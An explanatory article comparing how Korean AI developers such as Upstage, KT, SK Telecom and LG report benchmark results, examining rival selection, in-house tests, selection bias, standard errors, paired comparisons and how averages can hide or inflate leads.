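Upstage's Solar Open 2 came first in the company's own comparison on nine Korean tests. The table leaves out two models with lower averages, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 (77.5) and Upstage's older Solar Open 1 (67.0). Asterisks mark the tests that Upstage made.

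| Test | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro (professional exams) | 78.4 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 67.9 |
| CLIcK (language and culture) | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 53.5 |
| HAE-RAE (language and culture) | 73.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 38.5 |
| HRM8K (maths) | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| KBL (law) | 75.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| KorMedMCQA (medicine) | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
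| Ko-AIME 2025* (competition maths) | 97.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
| KBank-MMLU* (finance) | 80.8 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 68.9 |
| Ko-GDPval* (office work) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 68.3 |
| Average | 85.4 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 69.6 |

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* compares the model with two closed models, both fast-tier, because Upstage built it to compete with cheap closed services. The report limits the open-weight rivals to those with fewer than 320 billion parameters, the size range Upstage had designed for. These rules make sense for a customer who has already decided to buy a small model, but the comparison doesn't support a claim about the best closed models, since it included none of them.

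The size limit also kept out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open-weight rival with 1.6 trillion parameters. It appears only in a separate table for Ko-GDPval, where it scored 86.9 to Solar Open 2's 86.8. LG AI Research's model page for *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro and 91.6 on CLIcK, both higher than Solar Open 2's scores in Upstage's tests.

Ko-GDPval has 170 tasks from 58 occupations. In one, a compliance officer must check transactions against four money-laundering rules and deliver the findings as both a report and a spreadsheet. Upstage modelled the test on GDPval, an English test of paid work, and based the tasks on Korean law and business practice. A new test was justified because translating GDPval would not have covered Korean statutes. But Upstage also wrote office-work scenarios for training and credits them with part of the result. Its idea of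 Korean office work therefore shaped both the training and the test.

Ko-GDPval accounts for about two thirds of Solar Open 2's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's fast-tier model. On the six public Korean tests alone, Solar Open 2 averages 83.9 and GPT-5.4 mini averages 83.0, so the lead shrinks from 4.7 points to just under one. Solar Open 2 still comes first, but this is a more modest result than "highest Korean average" suggests.

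Claude Haiku's scores on the two culture tests also look oddly low next to its 87.0 in medicine. The model may have little knowledge of Korean culture, or the scoring program may have failed to recognize many of its answers.

### Who the rivals were

Other Korean vendors have reported first places too, each against a different set of rivals.

| Korean model | Tests | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
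| Solar Open 2 | Nine Korean tests, three in-house | Solar Open 1, MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini | First on average |
| KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base | Public tests and three in-house ones | Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | First in culture, general knowledge and following instructions |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | KS-Eval, in-house | A.X K1, Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 | First in two of four categories |
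| LG's K-EXAONE | Thirteen tests in the state contest | The models of Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI | First in ten |

None of these comparisons includes a closed flagship, and only Upstage's includes any closed model.

Mi:dm 2.0 Base has 11.5 billion parameters, so rivals with 8 to 14 billion are a fair match for size. KT's *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the company's three tests. K-Pragmatics and K-Referential cover honorifics, proverbs and inferences that depend on Korean customs. Ko-Sovereign, which KT developed with Korea University's Research Institute of Korean Studies, covers nine subjects, including history and law.

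KT points out that Korean models matched or beat foreign ones of similar size, and takes this as a sign that its tests capture what is hard about Korean. That reasoning is circular if KT also uses the same scores to show that its model is good at Korean. KT would need other evidence that the tests work, such as blind comparisons by Korean readers. It did run a blind evaluation, in which Mi:dm beat Qwen3-14B by 89.5 to 74.3 on open questions, but it kept only the results on which its three evaluators agreed, which may have removed the closest cases.

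The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes how SK Telecom uses KS-Eval, its 1,800-question benchmark. After each round of testing, the company analyses the failures, uses the findings to prepare more training data, trains the model further and tests it again. This is a good way to improve a model, but it makes KS-Eval a poor test for comparing that model with others. SK Telecom had studied A.X K2's mistakes on these tasks, while Alibaba and Zhipu AI had no chance to do the same for Qwen and GLM.

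K-EXAONE's ten first places come from the contest's first round, where it competed against four other Korean models. LG said its model also had the highest average of the five, 72 points, according to The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results*. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) compares the model with foreign open-weight models on five Korean tests, and foreign models lead on all five, DeepSeek-V3.2 on four and Qwen3-235B on the fifth. On KMMLU-Pro, K-EXAONE also scored slightly lower than LG's much smaller EXAONE 4.0, by 67.3 to 67.7.

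### Does it matter who wrote the test?

If a test's authors work for a company that builds models, that is a reason to check the test but not to dismiss its results. Some of KMMLU's authors work at Naver Cloud, and Hong and colleagues, who made KMMLU-Pro, mostly work at LG. Yet GPT-4 came first on KMMLU, well ahead of Naver's models, and OpenAI's o1 came first on KMMLU-Pro, well ahead of LG's.

The same KMMLU results could still support different headlines. A Naver press release could truthfully say that HyperCLOVA X beat Google's Gemini Pro by 3.2 points overall, or that it beat GPT-4 by nine points in Korean history. A buyer who read either claim would not learn that GPT-4 beat HyperCLOVA X by 6.6 points on the whole test.

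One way to check an in-house test is to compare its results with those of a public test of the same ability. KT's tests do fairly well by this standard. On Korean society and culture, Mi:dm led Qwen3-14B by an average of 14.8 points on the three in-house tests and by 13.1 on the public HAE-RAE. Qwen3-14B also narrowly beat Mi:dm on K-Pragmatics, by 86.7 to 86.5. If KT had designed its tests to favour Mi:dm, Mi:dm would probably have won K-Pragmatics too.

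Results from LG's in-house safety test, KGC-Safety, agree less well with public evidence. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* reports scores of 97.83 for K-EXAONE, 92.48 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 66.15 for Qwen3-235B. On WildJailbreak, a public test of resistance to harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b came first with 98.2, followed by K-EXAONE with 89.9 and Qwen with 85.5. K-EXAONE's lead over Qwen shrinks from about 32 points on LG's test to about 4 on the public one. This doesn't prove that LG's test is biased, because it also covers Korean social issues, on which a Chinese model may really do badly. But a buyer shouldn't read 97.83 as a score for safety in general.

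Another check is whether different companies get the same score for the same model. On KMMLU-Pro, Upstage gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash 78.9 and SK Telecom gives it 78.8. SK Telecom and LG differ by one point on Qwen3.5 and by less on GLM-5.1. The companies agree closely even though they all have commercial reasons to understate their rivals' scores.

This agreement also allows rough comparisons between models in different companies' reports. A.X K2 scored 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro in SK Telecom's tests, Solar Open 2 scored 78.4 in Upstage's, and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 69.1 in LG's. K-EXAONE 2.0 trails the other two by over nine points, more than small differences between the companies' methods can explain.

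#### When a model's mistakes choose the questions

A selection rule that looks neutral can also introduce bias. KMMLU-Hard, the set on which Son and colleagues tested written reasoning, contains only questions that at least one of four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4) had got wrong. Excluding the questions that all four got right removes only correct answers from their results, but it also removes some wrong answers from any other model's results.

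Let $a$ be the share of the original questions that all four got right, and let $r$ be the share of those that a fifth model gets right. If one of the four and the fifth model both score $s$ on the original test, their scores on the hard set are

$$\text{one of the four: } \frac{s-a}{1-a} \qquad \text{fifth model: } \frac{s-ra}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model from the group of four and the fifth model both score 60% on the original test. All four models in the group get the same 30% of the questions right, and the fifth model gets nine tenths of those right. Once those questions are removed, the model from the group scores 30/70, or 42.9%, and the fifth scores 33/70, or 47.1%. The selection has put the fifth model 4.3 points ahead, although the two are equally good.

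KMMLU-Hard is useful for comparing models outside the group of four, but it is unfair to HyperCLOVA X in a comparison with newer models.

SK Telecom dealt openly with a similar problem in LongBench v2, a test on long documents. The test's makers describe it as entirely English, but SK Telecom found Chinese characters in 87 of its 503 questions and excluded those questions for every model. This moved A.X K2 from third place (62.2%) to second (63.9%). Because the filter changed the ranking, the company reported both sets of results.

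### Best against best, equal size or equal cost

LG's own figures show that the winner can depend on which models are considered a fair match. The averages below cover the five Korean tests in its K-EXAONE report: KMMLU-Pro, KoBALT, CLIcK, HRM8K and LG's own test on long Korean documents. All three models are mixtures of experts, which need memory for all their parameters but use only a fraction of them to process each token.

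| | K-EXAONE | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 236 billion | 235 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 23 billion | 22 billion | 37 billion |
| Korean average with reasoning | 78.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Korean average without reasoning | 71.6 | 75.1 | 76.9 |

DeepSeek scores highest if size is ignored. Between the two models of equal size, K-EXAONE scores higher with reasoning and Qwen scores higher without it. A vendor could truthfully announce any of these results. Most buyers would first need to know whether they can accept the extra time and expense of long reasoning.

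The argument for comparing models of similar size is that it shows how well a developer used its resources. According to LG's report, Korea has fewer AI data centres and chips than the leading countries, and this had kept earlier Korean models at tens of billions of parameters. Comparing such a model with one twenty times as large mainly measures the difference in resources. Matching for size doesn't always favour the domestic model, though. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters and GLM-5.1 has 754 billion, but GLM-5.1 leads by 6.7 points on KMMLU-Pro and 4.5 on CLIcK. Qwen3.5, with little more than half as many parameters, leads K-EXAONE 2.0 by even more on KMMLU-Pro.

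Most closed models also can't be matched by size, because their owners don't publish it, so outsiders can compare them only by price or tier. Tier is a weak basis for a match because "mini" or "Flash" describes a model's place in its vendor's range, not its strength. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has more parameters than Solar Open 2.

A buyer usually cares most about cost. In the KLEAR results of Kim and colleagues, Qwen3.5 used about twelve times as many tokens per question as GPT-6.1 Sol (4,300 against 350), so it is cheaper per question only if its price per output token is less than a twelfth of GPT's. Since Qwen also got fewer questions right (71.1% against 92.0%), its price has to be below about a sixteenth for each correct answer to cost less:

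$$\frac{4{,}300/0.711}{350/0.920} \approx 16$$

The price gap between two models, such as GPT-4o and Sarvam 105B, can be large enough to change which one wins when a buyer looks for the cheapest correct answer. But a low price doesn't make Qwen more accurate.

Free offers make comparisons by price even less reliable. 황 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* that LG had opened its new K-EXAONE 2.5 to developers and companies at no charge. No paid model can match that on cost per answer. But LG can end the offer, and a customer who then wants to run the model itself will have to pay for the hardware. LG's instructions for K-EXAONE 2.0, which the new version builds on, specify sixteen Nvidia H200 processors.

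Which models to compare depends on the purpose of the comparison. A government that wants to know whether its developers have caught up should compare the best models on both sides, whatever they cost. If it wants to know whether its developers use their processors well, it should compare models of similar size or training computation. A school should compare the models it can afford on the work it wants them to do.

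### How large a lead has to be

A test is a sample. SK Telecom's 496 common-sense questions stand for the many thousands it could have written, and with another 496, every model would have got a slightly different score. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right and the test has $n$ of them, the typical size of this variation is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

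A.X K2 scored 57.45% on these questions, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.5745 \times 0.4255 / 496}$, or about 2.2 points. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the score would be within two standard errors, or 4.4 points, of the true value.

Qwen3.5 scored 56.40%, with almost the same standard error. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{2.22^2 + 2.23^2} \approx 3.1$$

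A.X K2's lead of 1.05 points is a third of that. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about three times out of four, simply because of which questions the test happened to include.

The same calculation separates solid leads from weak ones elsewhere. As a rough rule, chance is an unlikely explanation for a lead only if the lead is at least twice its standard error.

| Lead | Questions | Size in points | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
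|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 over Qwen3.5, common sense | 496 | 1.05 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| A.X K2 over GLM-5.1, following instructions | 426 | 0.60 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.1 over A.X K2, long documents | 490 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 over A.X K2, science and technology | 388 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X over GPT-4, Korean history | 100 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 over HyperCLOVA X, Korea-specific questions | 1,305 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
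| GPT-4 over HyperCLOVA X, all of KMMLU | 35,030 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 17.5 |

A.X K2's leads in the two KS-Eval categories where it came first could easily be due to chance, while its deficits in the categories it lost are larger and more reliable. Its 19.5-point gain over A.X K1 in common sense is far too large to be chance. The KS-Eval figures are approximate because SK Telecom weights the tasks in each category equally and some tasks give partial credit. If one task has very few questions, the true error is larger.

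HyperCLOVA X's nine-point lead in Korean history is also less certain than it looks. KMMLU has 45 subjects, and the more subjects a reader looks through, the more likely it is that one of them shows a large lead by luck. But one would expect a Korean model to do well in Korean history, and in KT's results Mi:dm 2.0 led Qwen3-14B by 16 points in the same subject. The standard error of a difference on 100 questions can't exceed 7.1 points, so that lead is more than twice its standard error. Leads by two Korean models in the same subject are better evidence than either lead alone, although Qwen3-14B is a much weaker rival than GPT-4.

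GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X were effectively tied on the Korea-specific questions. GPT-4's lead over the whole test is too large to be explained by sampling error.

A small test can't show whether a small lead is due to chance. If two models each get about half the questions right, a test needs about 20,000 questions for a one-point lead to reach twice its standard error. KMMLU is that large, but KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK are not. On CLIcK, A.X K2 scores 91.6 and Solar Open 2 scores 90.7, a gap of about one standard error.

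Adding questions to a test reduces only the error due to chance. The 2.7-point gap between LG's and Kakao's KMMLU scores for the same Qwen model is several times what chance would produce on 35,030 questions, so a test ten times as long would not have removed it.

### Comparing the answers question by question

Treating the two scores as independent samples usually overstates the error in the difference between them, because both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference may hardly change. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions on which the models disagree.

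Let $b$ be the share of questions that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If A.X K2 and Qwen3.5 disagreed on only 15% of the 496 common-sense questions, or about 74, A.X K2 would have won about 40 of them and Qwen3.5 about 35. A paired comparison would then cut the standard error of the lead from 3.1 points to 1.7, but the lead would still be too small to rule out chance.

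Comparing the models question by question could change the conclusion for Korean history, where HyperCLOVA X got nine more of the 100 questions right than GPT-4. If HyperCLOVA X alone got 20 questions right and GPT-4 alone got 11 right, the standard error of the lead is 5.5 points and the lead could still be luck. If HyperCLOVA X got every question right that GPT-4 did, the two differed on only nine questions, the standard error is 2.9 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Both cases give the same total scores, so readers need both models' answers to each question to tell which one applies.

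Upstage published a paired result of this kind. In a blind comparison of replies in 835 turns of Korean conversation, the judges preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6%, and the rest were ties. The lead is 17.5 points and the paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.441 + 0.266 - 0.175^2}{835}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The lead is about six times its error. Turns from the same conversation are not fully independent, so the true error is somewhat larger, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the lead. This is much stronger statistical evidence for Solar Open 2 than its half-point lead over the same model in the table of nine tests. The comparison is also closer to what users see, though Upstage chose the conversations.

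KT writes that it tested its results for statistical significance, but its score tables contain no standard errors or significance marks. A reader can calculate a rough standard error for a score if the number of questions is known, but calculating one for a paired comparison of two models requires their answers to each question.

### What an average hides

Averaging several tests can make a ranking look more settled than it is. In Upstage's table, Solar Open 2 has an average lead of 0.54 points over DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it leads on five tests and trails on four. Each test counts for a ninth of the average, however many questions it has. The American AIME competition has 30 problems a year, so Ko-AIME 2025 presumably has 30 as well. One problem is then worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.37 points in the average. Ko-GDPval is also small, with 170 tasks. If these two tests are treated as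 independent samples, they alone could give the average lead a standard error of nearly 0.6 points.

A single test can also dominate an average when its scores vary more than those of the other tests. Solar Open 1 scored 3.4 on Ko-GDPval and Solar Open 2 scored 86.8. This test accounts for half of the new model's 18.4-point gain in the average. Without it, the gain is 10.4 points, which is still large but suggests that the model's Korean improved less.

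KS-Eval shows the opposite problem, in which an average hides large differences. SK Telecom doesn't combine the four categories, and for good reason:

| Category | A.X K2 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.5 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| Long documents | 66.9 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
| Science and technology | 75.5 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Simple average | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

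The three models have practically the same average score, but a law firm that has to search long contracts would probably prefer GLM, and an engineering company would prefer Qwen.

The weight given to each type of question can also change which model ranks first. SK Telecom's test of Korean manufacturing knowledge has 670 questions with an answer and 166 that the model should decline to answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. The company scores the two types separately and weights them equally, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. A.X K2 leads Qwen3.5 by 69.0 to 67.4. If the weights were proportional to the number of questions, Qwen3.5 would lead by about 75.4 to 73.8. Equal weights suit a factory where a confident wrong answer could damage a machine, but if staff check every answer before acting on it, proportional weights are a better fit.
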